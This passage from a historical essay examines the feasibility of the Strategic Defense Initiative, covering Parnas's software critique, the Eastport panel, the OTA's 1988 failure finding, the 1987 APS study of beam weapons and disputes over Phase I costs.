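Parnas also considered whether better programming methods could rescue the project. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild an existing real-time program with the methods that academics recommended. They expected this to take two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985. He had learned that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had built something similar before, which nobody had done in the case of SDI.

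Another hope was to prove mathematically that the software was correct. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Even a proof for a much larger program would show only that the program met its specification, the written account of what it should do, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for fighting unknown weapons.

### Two kinds of artificial intelligence

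Some people hoped that AI would do what ordinary programming could not. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had begun the Strategic Computing program in 1983 and planned to spend about $600 million on it over five years. DARPA promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and proposed to demonstrate these abilities in a self-driving land vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Contractors also made claims about AI for SDI itself. Fiala, a software engineer at Rockwell, argued that AI was advanced enough for 32 percent of space and SDI software to use it. His main evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

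In a separate essay on AI, Parnas complained that people used the term for two different things. He called the first AI-1, the use of computers for any problem that had previously required human intelligence. What counts as AI-1 changes over time, because people stop calling a task AI once they understand how a program does it. The second, AI-2, was a technique in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode them. A speech-recognition program that relied on probability theory would count as AI-1 but not AI-2.

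Parnas had seen outstanding AI-1 work, but each success came from studying one problem closely and using ordinary science, so it gave SDI no general method to use. He considered AI-2 dangerous because the rules that experts report are often inconsistent, incomplete or wrong. Programmers deal with each failure by adding another rule, until nobody can predict what the program will do. The expert system that everyone cited as a success chose configurations for VAX computers, and Parnas had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare".

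A simpler objection applied however good the technique became. Expert systems copy human experts, and some of SDI's tasks had no experts to copy. Parnas asked whether any person could look at objects coasting through space and reliably say which were warheads.

The panel's remaining members largely agreed with him about AI. The Eastport group told SDIO not to expect a "magic bullet" and said that AI, expert systems, automatic programming and program verification would not be enough by themselves. It mentioned Strategic Computing favorably, but only as one of several programs producing faster hardware.

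### The case for loose coordination

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought the critics were abusing their authority. In a letter of July 31, McCarthy (1985) wrote that they were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. His draft paper *Computing for SDI* (1985) argues that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas's essays made a weaker claim, that the proofs of the day were tiny and that nobody knew what to prove.

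The Eastport group had a better reply to Parnas, who had complained that none of the panel's members had ever built battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if SDI continued. In its report, finished in December 1985, the panel concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed within several years. But it also judged that the contractors' designs it had seen were not feasible, because they required excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total.

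The panel wanted to simplify the software by changing the design of the whole defense. The contractors had followed an idealized model in which every part of the system shared information about every object in the sky. A bank needs something like this because losing one transaction makes its accounts wrong, but a missile defense does not need it. The panel proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups that would mostly act on their own, while human commanders kept central authority. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same warhead, but the panel found that, in certain cases, using tight coordination to prevent this improved performance by only about 20 percent.

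A loosely coordinated defense would give up little performance to gain reliability. If a tightly coordinated defense stops 20 percent more warheads when it works, but has more than a one-in-six chance of collapsing completely, the looser defense stops more on average.

Loose coordination was also supposed to answer the objection about testing. The panel pointed out that the United States trusted its nuclear missiles even though it had also never fired them all at once. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume that about 80 percent of such missiles will hit their targets in a war, because a fault in one does not usually cause a fault in another. If battle groups were equally independent, testing a few would show how hundreds would perform.

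The word "independent" is the weak point in the panel's comparison. Missiles of the same type fail separately when the cause is a bad valve or a loose wire, but as the Office of Technology Assessment explained, copies of a faulty program fail in exactly the same way under the same conditions. A hundred battle groups running the same program could all mistake the same new decoy for a warhead, and tests against American-made decoys would not have revealed the problem. The comparison also leaves out the opponent. An American missile aimed at a silo has a fixed target, while a defensive system has to deal with whatever the attacker has most recently invented.

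Loose coordination therefore answered part of Parnas's case. It would have made the software smaller, limited the damage from a broken link and allowed more informative tests. But the designers still would not have known what the Soviet Union would do. Loose coordination was also hard to combine with adaptive preferential defense, which works only if some part of the system tracks how many warheads are heading for each target across the country.

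### Whether imperfect software would do

SDI's defenders often replied that software did not have to be perfect. The Eastport group accepted that a program of this size would contain errors and wanted a system that could tolerate them. It cited the space shuttle, where software errors had delayed launches but none had appeared in the code that controlled ascent and descent.

Parnas agreed that counting errors was beside the point, since a program can work despite thousands of trivial errors and fail because of a single serious one. He wrote in a 1987 letter that what mattered was whether the software would work acceptably the first time its users needed it, and whether anyone could know that they had found the last serious error.

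How reliable the software had to be also depended on the purpose of the defense. Hoffman's more modest plan required only that Soviet generals doubt their attack would succeed. Since they could not test the American software either, they would have had to consider that it might work. Parnas's argument is much weaker against this version of SDI, although the United States could not have counted on the untested software if the Soviets attacked anyway.

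The uncertainty about SDI's purpose was a problem for programmers. Developers of large systems at a 1987 Office of Technology Assessment workshop agreed unanimously that work on the software should not start until someone had clearly stated what the system was required to do. The Navy had already had trouble with requirements that changed during development. One year into work on the combat software for a new class of destroyers, it added a requirement for active electronic warfare, then dropped it a year later. On the first ship's maiden voyage, the commander reported that the software's deficiencies prevented the ship from performing its function.

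### The 1988 finding on catastrophic failure

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study SDI's feasibility, particularly its software. Parnas sat on the advisory panel, as did Charles Seitz of the Eastport group and Gerold Yonas, formerly SDIO's chief scientist. The office finished a classified report in August 1987 and published an unclassified version in May 1988, without three chapters on countermeasures that the Pentagon refused to release.

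The office found "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a drop in performance of at least 90 percent, so that a defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer. It admitted that the threshold was arbitrary, and it did not estimate the probability beyond calling it large enough to take seriously. In April 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system would "likely" fail in this way, a stronger claim than the office had made.

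The finding rested on experience with earlier systems. The long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and correction. The closest precedent for SDI was Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s that covered a small area, and its developers had tested it against one or two missiles at a time. While testing the prototype, they found they had prepared the software for the wrong set of faults. They fixed this in only a few weeks because they had designed the program to make such changes easy, but they would not have had that long during a war. Estimates of the size of SDI's software ranged from 2 to 30 times that of the largest existing systems.

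Precautions against failure could also cause failures. The space shuttle carried four identical computers that voted on critical calculations, plus a fifth that ran a different program in case the others failed. On one early launch attempt, the backup program could not synchronize with the four main computers, and NASA postponed the flight 20 minutes before liftoff.

SDIO officials answered that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the office's findings and adopted the Eastport argument that decentralizing the system would simplify its software. Neither reply shows that the chance of catastrophic failure was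 small. But the office's finding was also an expert judgment, and nobody could have settled the matter by experiment, which was the critics' main point.

### What has changed since the 1980s

Parts of the case against the software are out of date. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the software problems to ease little in the foreseeable future because programming methods were improving slowly, and Parnas did not expect 20 more years of research to enable him to build the system. Methods have improved a great deal since then. In 2009, researchers completed a correctness proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, many times longer than the programs Parnas had in mind. Engineers can also simulate far more battles than they could in 1985. The rule-based programs that Parnas called AI-2 are no longer what most people mean by AI.

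His points about the enemy hold up much better today. A proof can show that a program follows its specification, but not that the specification describes the decoys an opponent will build next year. Simulations have the same limitation because they include only the attacks someone thought of.

The Patriot, a defense against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, has since provided some evidence from real wars. Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology, reviewed its record in *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Before the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had intercepted six targets on a test range. In the war it missed in at least 28 of 29 attempts, largely because Iraq's Scud missiles broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and corkscrewed unpredictably. Iraq had not even planned this as a countermeasure.

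Another failure came from the software alone. Patriot's designers had assumed crews would use it for a few hours at a time, but in the Gulf it ran for days, and a small timing error kept growing. On February 25, 1991, the error caused a battery to miss a Scud that killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran, a day before the corrected software arrived.

Patriot also shows that such systems can improve. In the 2003 Iraq war, according to the Army, a newer version disabled all nine missiles that threatened places it was defending. Its developers had had twelve years to learn from the earlier failures, and it faced a limited set of targets. Slayton concludes that such a defense is proven against those targets and that nobody should assume it will do as well against others. A defense against thousands of nuclear warheads could not be improved in this way, because it would have to work in its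 first war.

### Parnas on modern AI

Parnas has extended his criticism to newer kinds of AI. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, his 2017 column in Communications of the ACM, objects to machine learning on much the same grounds as he had objected to expert systems. He wrote that programs that improve by using data may fail in unusual situations, and that people cannot trust a device unless they know how it works. He also warned against demonstrations, because the person giving one avoids the cases in which the program fails. In a 2018 talk, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that AI techniques would make software "even less trustworthy."

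He was wrong about what the technology could do. He wrote in the column that neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain, could perform only simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient. Neural networks now hold conversations and write working software much better than any hand-written program has. His concern about trust does not depend on that mistake, since a capable system can still fail in a situation that its developers never tested.

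This limits what his SDI essays can contribute to an argument about AGI. The political scientist James Fearon has since used the problem of untestability in such an argument. The SDI essays give a reason to distrust software that must work the first time against an enemy trying to defeat it. Most AI systems are different because millions of people use them every day and expose errors that developers can correct, much as engineers did with the telephone network. An AI that had to direct a country's defense against a surprise nuclear attack would have the same problem as the SDI software.

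Parnas also worried about systems that almost always work, because people come to depend on them and may not notice when they fail. Slayton's essay gives an example from missile defense rather than AI. In 2003 the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The part of the software meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles performed poorly, and Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy fighter, killing three airmen.

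## The American Physical Society's assessment of beam weapons, 1987

Parnas's objection to the software would have applied even if every weapon it controlled had worked perfectly. Meanwhile, the American Physical Society, the association of physicists that reviewed missile defense again in 2025, was examining whether some of those weapons could work. It studied directed-energy weapons, which destroy targets with lasers or particle beams and were to play a crucial part in the defense Reagan had described.

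The society's council authorized the study in November 1983 because physicists disagreed widely about Reagan's proposal. The Pentagon welcomed the study, and according to Physics Today, DeLauer wrote that December that an independent study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims". Two laser specialists led the work: Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Their 14 colleagues came from universities, industry, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and West Point.

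The group had access to classified research, so the government had to clear its report. In September 1986 the group sent SDIO a draft of more than 800 typed pages. SDIO considered about half of the draft classified, and just before Christmas the two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph. Members replaced many passages with their own calculations or with references to published work. In March 1987 SDIO returned a version with cuts that the group refused to accept, and Patel negotiated the return of some of the material. The report ran to 424 pages in print, and the society released it on April 23.

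*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, 1987) covered only beam weapons and the equipment needed to aim and power them. It did not review kinetic interceptors, which destroy a missile or warhead by colliding with it. This omission soon mattered because SDIO shifted its emphasis to kinetic interceptors while the study was under way. The report listed software reliability and the complexity of the whole system as important problems but did not examine them in detail, and it left out cost, manpower, arms control and strategic stability.

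### How beam weapons work

Most of the candidate lasers, like the X-ray laser at Livermore, amplified light with excited atoms or molecules. They differed mainly in how they supplied the energy for excitation.

A chemical laser gets its energy from burning fuel. A combustor produces atomic fluorine, which reacts with hydrogen to form vibrating hydrogen fluoride molecules. The molecules release their surplus energy as infrared light with a wavelength of 2.8 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). Because the fuel supplies the energy, the laser is fairly compact and suits a satellite. It could not work from the ground, since air absorbs this wavelength. In space, the laser's vibrations and exhaust would cause problems. A related laser uses iodine and emits at 1.3 micrometers, which can pass through the atmosphere.

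In an excimer laser, an electron beam or an electrical discharge excites a gas mixture, and krypton and fluorine combine into a molecule that holds together only while it is excited. The molecule falls apart after giving off its light, so no unexcited molecules remain to absorb the beam. The laser emits ultraviolet pulses lasting about a millionth of a second. A strong enough pulse makes the missile's surface explode and sends a shock through the structure, whereas a continuous beam has to burn through the skin.

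In a free-electron laser, the light comes from electrons rather than molecules. An accelerator fires the electrons through a row of magnets whose field keeps changing direction, which makes them swing from side to side and radiate in step. The group mostly considered free-electron and excimer lasers based on the ground. Their beams would travel up to a relay mirror, perhaps in geostationary orbit, and from there to "fighting mirrors" in lower orbits that would aim them at missiles.

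Particle beams do their damage inside the target instead of on its surface. A neutral particle beam starts as hydrogen atoms with one extra electron each, which gives them the negative charge an accelerator needs to bring them to high speed. The device then strips off the extra electron to make the atoms neutral, because the Earth's magnetic field would bend a charged beam. Air ruins the beam by knocking off the atoms' remaining electrons, so it cannot reach below about 120 kilometers. The fast-burning boosters in Carter's paper would have been safe from it because they would burn out at 80 to 90 kilometers, but the buses they released would still have had to climb to altitudes the beam could reach.

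Another proposal was to fire a beam of electrons along a channel of electrically charged gas that a separate laser would create. The group also looked at the bomb-driven X-ray laser and considered its military usefulness unproven.

### How long it takes to destroy one missile

Even a perfect laser beam spreads. The angle between the middle of the beam and the edge of its central spot, in radians, is about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the mirror. A beam therefore spreads less if its wavelength is shorter or its mirror is bigger.

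The beam from a hydrogen fluoride laser with a flawless 10-meter mirror spreads at an angle of 1.22 × 2.8 micrometers ÷ 10 meters, or 0.34 millionths of a radian. On a missile 1,000 kilometers away, it makes a spot with a radius of 0.34 meters and an area of about 3,700 square centimeters. The following times assume that the beam loses nothing on the way, that its power spreads evenly over the spot, and that the missile fails once each square centimeter has received 10 kilojoules. A 200-kilowatt laser would need about 180 seconds to destroy the missile, slightly more than the burn time of an MX. A 1-megawatt laser would need 37 seconds and a 20-megawatt laser just under 2.

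Carter's paper for the Office of Technology Assessment uses a spot half as wide, because the beam is brightest at its center, and this cuts each of these times to a quarter. The true times lie between the two estimates.

Carter's estimate of 10 kilojoules is for a solid-fuel booster designed with modest care. He thought the Soviet Union's large liquid-fuel missiles of 1984 might fail at 1 kilojoule or less, and that a coat of heat shielding could double or triple a booster's resistance. Bloembergen's group based its power requirements on missiles with at least 1 gram of shielding per square centimeter. If Carter was right about shielding, 10 kilojoules is too low for a solid-fuel missile shielded this way.

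The time a laser spends on each missile determines how many satellites the defense needs. Carter calculated the number for 20-megawatt lasers with 10-meter mirrors, firing at an average range of 2,000 kilometers. Each missile would take 1.7 seconds, and the defense would have about 150 seconds to shoot, so one laser could destroy about 90 missiles. Destroying the 1,400 missiles in the Soviet force would take about 15 lasers. But only about one satellite in eleven would be in position at any moment, so the defense would need 160 satellites.

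The number of satellites needed depended heavily on what the Soviet Union did. The defense would need 320 if the Soviets doubled their missiles, 960 if they shielded the missiles and spun them so that no spot stayed in the beam, and between 800 and 1,600 if they used fast-burning boosters. Carter warned that the exact numbers meant little, but they show why the physicists cared so much about laser power.

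### Achieved and required performance

The table compares what engineers had demonstrated by 1987 with what Bloembergen's group thought a national missile defense would need.

| Component | Achieved | Required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | Over 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts | About 20 times |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts, as the stated gap implies | At least 100,000 times |
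| Excimer laser | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules per pulse, ideally ten times a second | At least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser at 1 micrometer | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Peak power of 100,000 to 1 million megawatts | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Neutral particle beam | Enough current or enough energy per particle, but not both | 0.1 ampere at a few hundred million electron volts | About 100 times |
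| Electron beam in a laser-made channel | 95 meters | Over 1,000 kilometers to destroy missiles | Over 10,000 times |
| Control of large mirror arrays | Several hundred actuators | 10,000 to 100,000 actuators | About 100 times |
| Correction for the atmosphere | Fewer than 100 actuators, at low power | Over 10,000 actuators, at high power | At least 100 times |

The first row corrects a mistake in the version of the report released in April, whose executive summary put the best chemical lasers at just over 200 kilowatts and the gap at a factor of 100 or more. According to Physics Today in June, the group had originally used the right number, but SDIO changed it during the classification review. SDIO relented after Aviation Week printed the true figure, and the group then corrected chapter 3 but forgot the summary. The group fixed the summary before the report appeared in Reviews of Modern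 Physics in July.

The corrected gap of 20 makes the chemical laser look closer to a weapon than it was. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987), by Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, the two cochairs pointed out that engineers could not make the record-holding laser much more powerful and would have to start again from a different design, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

The group also thought chemical lasers less attractive for missile defense than free-electron and excimer lasers, mainly because chemical lasers' long wavelengths require very large mirrors. Free-electron and excimer lasers, the most promising types, also needed the most improvement.

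### Mirrors, tracking, power and survival

A beam weapon needs a mirror to focus and steer its beam. The group judged that about 8 meters was the largest a single mirror could be and still turn quickly enough. Anything larger would have to combine several telescopes, with tens of thousands of actuators (small devices that push parts of the mirrors into place) to keep their light waves in step. Engineers had tried such techniques only at low power.

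The atmosphere would also distort beams from ground-based lasers. Turbulence bends the light, and a powerful beam heats the air, which spreads the beam further. The proposed remedy was to shine a weak reference light down from space, measure how the air distorted it, and reshape the mirror more than 1,000 times a second to cancel the distortion. At high power, the air might redistribute the beam in ways that no mirror could correct.

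Clouds would block the beam. The group calculated that five lasers in separate climates would give a 99.7 percent chance of at least one clear sky, and that seven would give 99.97 percent. These figures correspond to clouds blocking each site about 31 percent of the time, independently of the others. The United States would therefore need to build five to seven lasers for every one it expected to use.

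Another difficulty was locating the missile within its exhaust plume, which is far brighter than the rocket. The missile's position in the plume depends on altitude, fuel and engine design, some of which the attacker can change. The beam has to point to within less than a millionth of a radian, because an error of a millionth moves it by a meter at 1,000 kilometers, about three times the radius of the spot in the example. The group concluded that infrared sensors would have to be supplemented with radar or with lasers used like radar.

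The number of targets would rise enormously after the boost phase. The group estimated that the Soviet Union's existing boosters could release half a million or more warheads and decoys. A boost-phase defense that stopped 80 percent of the boosters would still leave 100,000 or more objects. If that was more than the later layers could track, their performance would collapse rather than decline slightly.

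In the April version, the group estimated that each satellite would need 100 to 700 kilowatts just to keep running, which would mean putting perhaps a hundred or more nuclear reactors in orbit. During a battle, a satellite with an electrically powered weapon might need a gigawatt, about the output of a commercial power plant. Generating that much power with chemical fuel would burn more than five tons a minute.

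The group also called the satellites' survivability "highly questionable at present". Their mirrors and sensors are much more fragile than a missile, and they follow known orbits, so an attacker has far longer to aim at them than the defender has to aim at a booster. A laser too weak for missile defense could still blind them. They would be most vulnerable during deployment, when too few were in orbit to protect one another.

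### What the group concluded

The Society's study group concluded that there was "insufficient information to decide whether the required extrapolations can or cannot be achieved". Most of the crucial components needed to improve by several orders of magnitude, and the improvements had to be compatible, since a brighter laser is useless if it destroys its own mirror. The group estimated that "even in the best of circumstances" it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn enough to judge whether beam weapons could be effective and survive attack.

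The group therefore did not declare beam weapons impossible. Petras Avizonis, a member who ran laser research at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told the Albuquerque Tribune that, with enough money and time, "there was no basic science that said you cannot do it". But the group estimated that a decision to build beam weapons would require at least ten more years of research, not that the weapons would be ready in ten years. By that estimate, the government would not know until 1997 or later whether to attempt the ground-based laser defense that Weinberger had suggested for the mid-1990s.

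This limits how SDI can serve as a precedent. The physicists assessed how far beam weapons had to go, at a time when officials were talking as if they already knew. They did not rule the technology out and then see events prove them right.

On April 24, a day after the study's release, the society's governing council issued its own statement, which summarized the study and then went well beyond it. The council thought an effective defense was likely to be "decades, if ever" away and opposed any early commitment to deploying SDI. Fourteen people who had worked on the study objected in an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987). They complained that the council had put its opinions on matters that "neither we nor they studied" on the same page as their findings. Val Fitch, the society's president, conceded that it might have been better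 not to restate the findings, but said he had seen only one mention of the council's statement in the press.

A year later the Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view, judging that it would take several more years of SDI research to find out whether such weapons were feasible.

### Disputes over the timetable

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) accepted much of the study's technical content. In a press release reprinted in its *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), SDIO called the individual chapters objective but the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also complained that the study described the technology at only one point in time, and that some technologies had since improved by several orders of magnitude. For example, researchers had operated a free-electron laser in visible light and had built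 a source of hydrogen ions that ran continuously and produced 50 percent more current than a particle beam needed.

These were real advances, but they did not close the largest gaps. Operating at a shorter wavelength did not demonstrate a gigawatt of average power. The full particle-beam current had been accelerated to 5 million electron volts, but the weapon needed a few hundred million. SDIO called the remaining step "a modest extrapolation", though it meant increasing the energy about 50 times.

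SDIO had a better case against the ten-year estimate, arguing that the group had provided no analysis to justify a specific timetable. Avizonis largely agreed. He called the figure an overgeneralization because some components were much more mature than others, and said the work might take more than ten years or much less. The estimate is best read as the judgment of people who knew the field.

*Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (Holmes, 1987), published by the Heritage Foundation, criticized the group's timetable as unsupported, but also as nothing new, since SDI's own scientists had long said that some beam weapons would take at least ten years. If so, the two sides agreed on the group's most famous finding. Holmes's main objection was that the group had ignored kinetic interceptors, which he thought the country could deploy in the 1990s. The group did ignore them, so its study cannot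 count as a verdict on SDI as a whole. Holmes also argued that physicists should not judge whether satellites would survive an attack without studying Soviet tactics, but many of the group's reasons were physical, such as the fragility of mirrors and the predictability of orbits.

### Disputes over the numbers

Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, made the most detailed criticism. He and Lowell Wood, the promoter of the X-ray laser, told House Republicans on May 19 that the report contained errors, some by a factor of 100 or more, and that all of them made missile defense look harder than it was. They also said that the chances of an effective defense within a decade, at moderate cost, were "quite reasonable".

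Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, went further at the same event, comparing the society's publishing standards to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. But Canavan told Physics Today that there had been "no cabal" and blamed the panel's mathematics, not its politics.

Several of the alleged errors are disagreements about what kind of defense to build, and against what. Wood and Canavan argued that a 5-megawatt chemical laser with a 4-meter mirror would be very effective against the missiles the Soviet Union already had. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, such a laser at 1,000 kilometers would take about 5 seconds to destroy a missile that fails at 1 kilojoule per square centimeter, but 46 seconds to destroy one that fails at 10 kilojoules per square centimeter. Bloembergen and Patel answered that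 their requirements were for realistic future missiles. This was the more sensible target, because the system would take many years to build and the Soviet Union could harden its missiles in that time.

The largest alleged error, a factor of 160, concerned the excimer laser. Canavan used the report's figure of 5 kilojoules per square centimeter and a spot with a radius of 10 centimeters, which gives 1.6 megajoules on the target, or about 6 megajoules at the laser after allowing for losses. The group had said 100 megajoules. If ten lasers each destroyed one missile a second, each would need 6 megawatts, compared with the 1,000 megawatts in the report.

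But the group's 1,000 megawatts was for a single laser destroying all ten missiles a second. Ten of Canavan's lasers would need 60 megawatts in total, so the two estimates differed by a factor of about 17. The difference came from the spot size. The cochairs replied that 10 centimeters was the minimum size for a valid laboratory test. They did not believe that a beam sent up through the atmosphere and around several mirrors could make a spot smaller than 30 centimeters to a meter. Patel had earlier told Physics Today that Canavan had applied a formula meant for X-rays. The argument about spot size is more convincing, because Canavan's analysis gave little attention to the relay mirrors.

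The dispute over free-electron lasers was similar. The group had assumed a single 1,000-megawatt laser, while Canavan wanted many 4-megawatt lasers. The cochairs calculated that 50 such lasers would already total 200 megawatts, and that the longer path and wider spot of a ground-based system would raise the requirement at least fivefold. Canavan reported that SDIO had agreed with him at a congressional hearing that a single laser did not have to deal with every missile. According to the cochairs, however, SDIO's own designers had already rejected using many small lasers on the ground.

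The critics did better on other points. Wood and Canavan estimated that a neutral particle beam would need a power supply of about 30 megawatts, not the gigawatt given in the executive summary. The cochairs later estimated 200 megawatts, with a range of 100 to 1,000, and reworded the passage. They also lowered their estimate of the power that satellites need in peacetime to around 100 kilowatts, roughly double the figure SDIO officials had given them. But SDIO's figure was several times what Wood and Canavan had claimed for even the largest satellites. The cochairs still wanted reactors because large solar panels would be easy to attack.

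Canavan was also right that the group had distributed the weight of anti-laser shielding unrealistically. He calculated that a shielded Soviet missile could carry only 30 to 50 percent of its usual warheads. The cochairs accepted his method but thought he had assumed twice as much shielding as necessary, and arrived at 60 to 70 percent. By either calculation, even if a defense only made the Soviet Union shield its missiles, it would have reduced the number of warheads each could carry.

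The errors in the chemical-laser figure and the particle-beam power supply both made missile defense look harder than it was, which fits the critics' complaint about one-sided errors. But they are poor evidence of bias, because SDIO's own classification review caused the chemical-laser error. Correcting both would not have changed the verdict, because the free-electron and excimer lasers that the group considered most promising would still have been orders of magnitude short of what was needed, and nobody had worked out how to keep satellites from being destroyed.

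The cochairs observed that both sides used the same equations but disagreed about the values to put into them. Each side had eminent physicists, so an outsider could not have settled the argument by counting experts. An outsider could, however, have asked which of the assumed values anyone had demonstrated at full scale. The cochairs said that Canavan's short ranges, rapid aiming, high beam quality and low losses were all far from being demonstrated at that scale.

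### High-energy lasers since 1987

Wood and Canavan's decade passed without a laser defense against long-range missiles. The government had put its money and attention elsewhere, so this does not prove that one was impossible. But later work ran into many of the same obstacles. An unclassified government report from about 2009, *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons*, described the first laser weapons on spacecraft as "conceivable within the next 20 years". It named power supply and waste heat disposal as probably the main limits.

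In February 2010 the Airborne Laser, a chemical iodine laser aboard a Boeing 747, destroyed a short-range, liquid-fuel ballistic missile in its boost phase off California. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had already told Congress that a useful version would need 20 to 30 times the power to fire from a safe distance, and the Pentagon ended the program soon after the test. The test showed that a laser can destroy a missile in flight, but it did not try the laser against an ICBM thousands of kilometers away or against hundreds of them at once.

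By then engineers were turning from chemical lasers to electric ones. Thomas Karr and James Trebes, two former heads of the Pentagon's directed-energy research, described the results in a lecture recorded in PSW Science's *The 2,492nd Meeting of the Society* (2024). The best lasers now generate light in glass fibers and deliver hundreds of kilowatts. The United States had deployed 22 directed-energy systems against "soft targets". Trebes expected the weapons to progress from drones and artillery to cruise missiles, with ballistic and hypersonic missiles among the last and hardest targets. The speakers said soldiers still distrusted these weapons because hardly anyone had tested them in battle.

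The newer fiber lasers produce hundreds of kilowatts, less than the chemical laser of 1987, but they emit at a shorter wavelength, about 1 micrometer, so the same mirror focuses their light into a spot about one-eighth the area. With the flawless 10-meter mirror of the earlier example, a 300-kilowatt fiber laser would need about 16 seconds to destroy a missile 1,000 kilometers away, compared with 37 seconds for the 1-megawatt chemical laser. Nobody has put a laser weapon with a mirror that large into orbit.

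## Missed schedules, rising costs and changed designs, 1987 to 2026

By the time the physicists published their study, SDI's managers had planned a defense that could start without beam weapons. Weinberger and his top advisers worked out the plan in the fall of 1986 and called it Phase I. It would use kinetic interceptors, some orbiting aboard satellites to ram Soviet missiles as they climbed and others launched from the ground to hit warheads in midcourse. Lasers and particle beams would follow in later phases.

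Reagan approved the outline in December 1986. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history of the program, the aims included disrupting a Soviet first strike and stopping small or accidental attacks. This was close to the partial defense Hoffman had recommended and far from a shield that would stop every missile. In September 1987 Weinberger let Phase I move into the prototype stage. The president was to decide by the summer of 1993 whether to build it.

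### Nitze's two tests

To be justified, the system had to do more than hit missiles. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, the arms control official who had received Teller's letter about the desk-sized laser, set two further conditions, which Reagan adopted as policy later that year. The first was that the defense had to survive a direct attack. If the Soviet Union could disable it, it would protect nobody and would give Moscow a reason to attack it early in a crisis.

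The second requirement was that the defense be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that expanding it had to cost less than the extra missiles or other measures needed to overcome the expansion. Otherwise the Soviet Union could offset every improvement for less than the United States had spent on it. Because the test compares the cost of each side's next step, a defense's total cost does not determine whether it passes.

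The second test is particularly hard for interceptors in orbit to pass. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so it cannot stay above a missile field. Suppose one interceptor in ten is within reach of a Soviet launch site at any moment. If the Soviet Union adds 100 missiles at that site and can launch them together, the United States needs 100 more interceptors within reach, and so about 1,000 more in orbit, even if every one hits. To pass Nitze's test, each interceptor, including its share of the satellite and the launch, would have to cost less than a tenth as much as a missile.

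The defense could use fewer satellites if the Soviet Union spread the new missiles across its territory, because more of the satellites would then be close enough to intercept them, as the Eastport group had calculated.

### Why the price of Phase I fell by half

SDIO's first estimate, in June 1987, was that acquiring and deploying Phase I would cost $75.6 billion to $145.7 billion in fiscal 1988 dollars. The estimate was $115.4 billion a year later and $69.1 billion by October 1988. A House subcommittee asked GAO to explain the drop from the original high figure of $145.7 billion. Conahan (1989), in *GAO's Views on SDIO's Phase I Cost Estimate*, attributed two-thirds of it to the space-based interceptors, whose estimated cost had fallen from $69.3 billion to $17.7 billion.

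About $18.8 billion of that saving came from planning roughly half as many interceptors, because SDIO and the Air Force expected each one to be more capable. Another $18.7 billion came from changes to the design and the program. For example, SDIO shrank the satellites that would carry the interceptors and dropped the space tests planned for the prototype stage. The last $14.1 billion came from a different cost model. The 1987 model used the prices of older systems built one at a time, while the 1988 model assumed large advances in technology and mass production.

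The cost estimate for a sensor that a rocket would lift into space during an attack changed in a similar way. SDIO first priced the sensor as a satellite. The Army then priced it as a missile, which cut the estimate by $700 million, and correcting an arithmetic mistake cut it by another $500 million.

Some of this was defensible, since a device that spends a few minutes in space probably is more like a missile than a satellite. But Conahan told the subcommittee that nobody had yet fully designed, built or tested any part of Phase I, and that some of the necessary technology did not exist. In May 1990 GAO reported that errors had made the $69.1 billion estimate $2.1 billion too low, and that optimistic assumptions had lowered it by at least another $5 billion. These amounts add up to about a tenth of the total, so the auditors did not show that the new figure was wildly wrong. But they could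 correct only what they could measure, and nobody had price records for things no factory had ever made.

The estimate also left out $2.8 billion a year for operation and support, and the cost of the later phases, which SDIO had not yet calculated. Reagan's larger goal depended on those phases.

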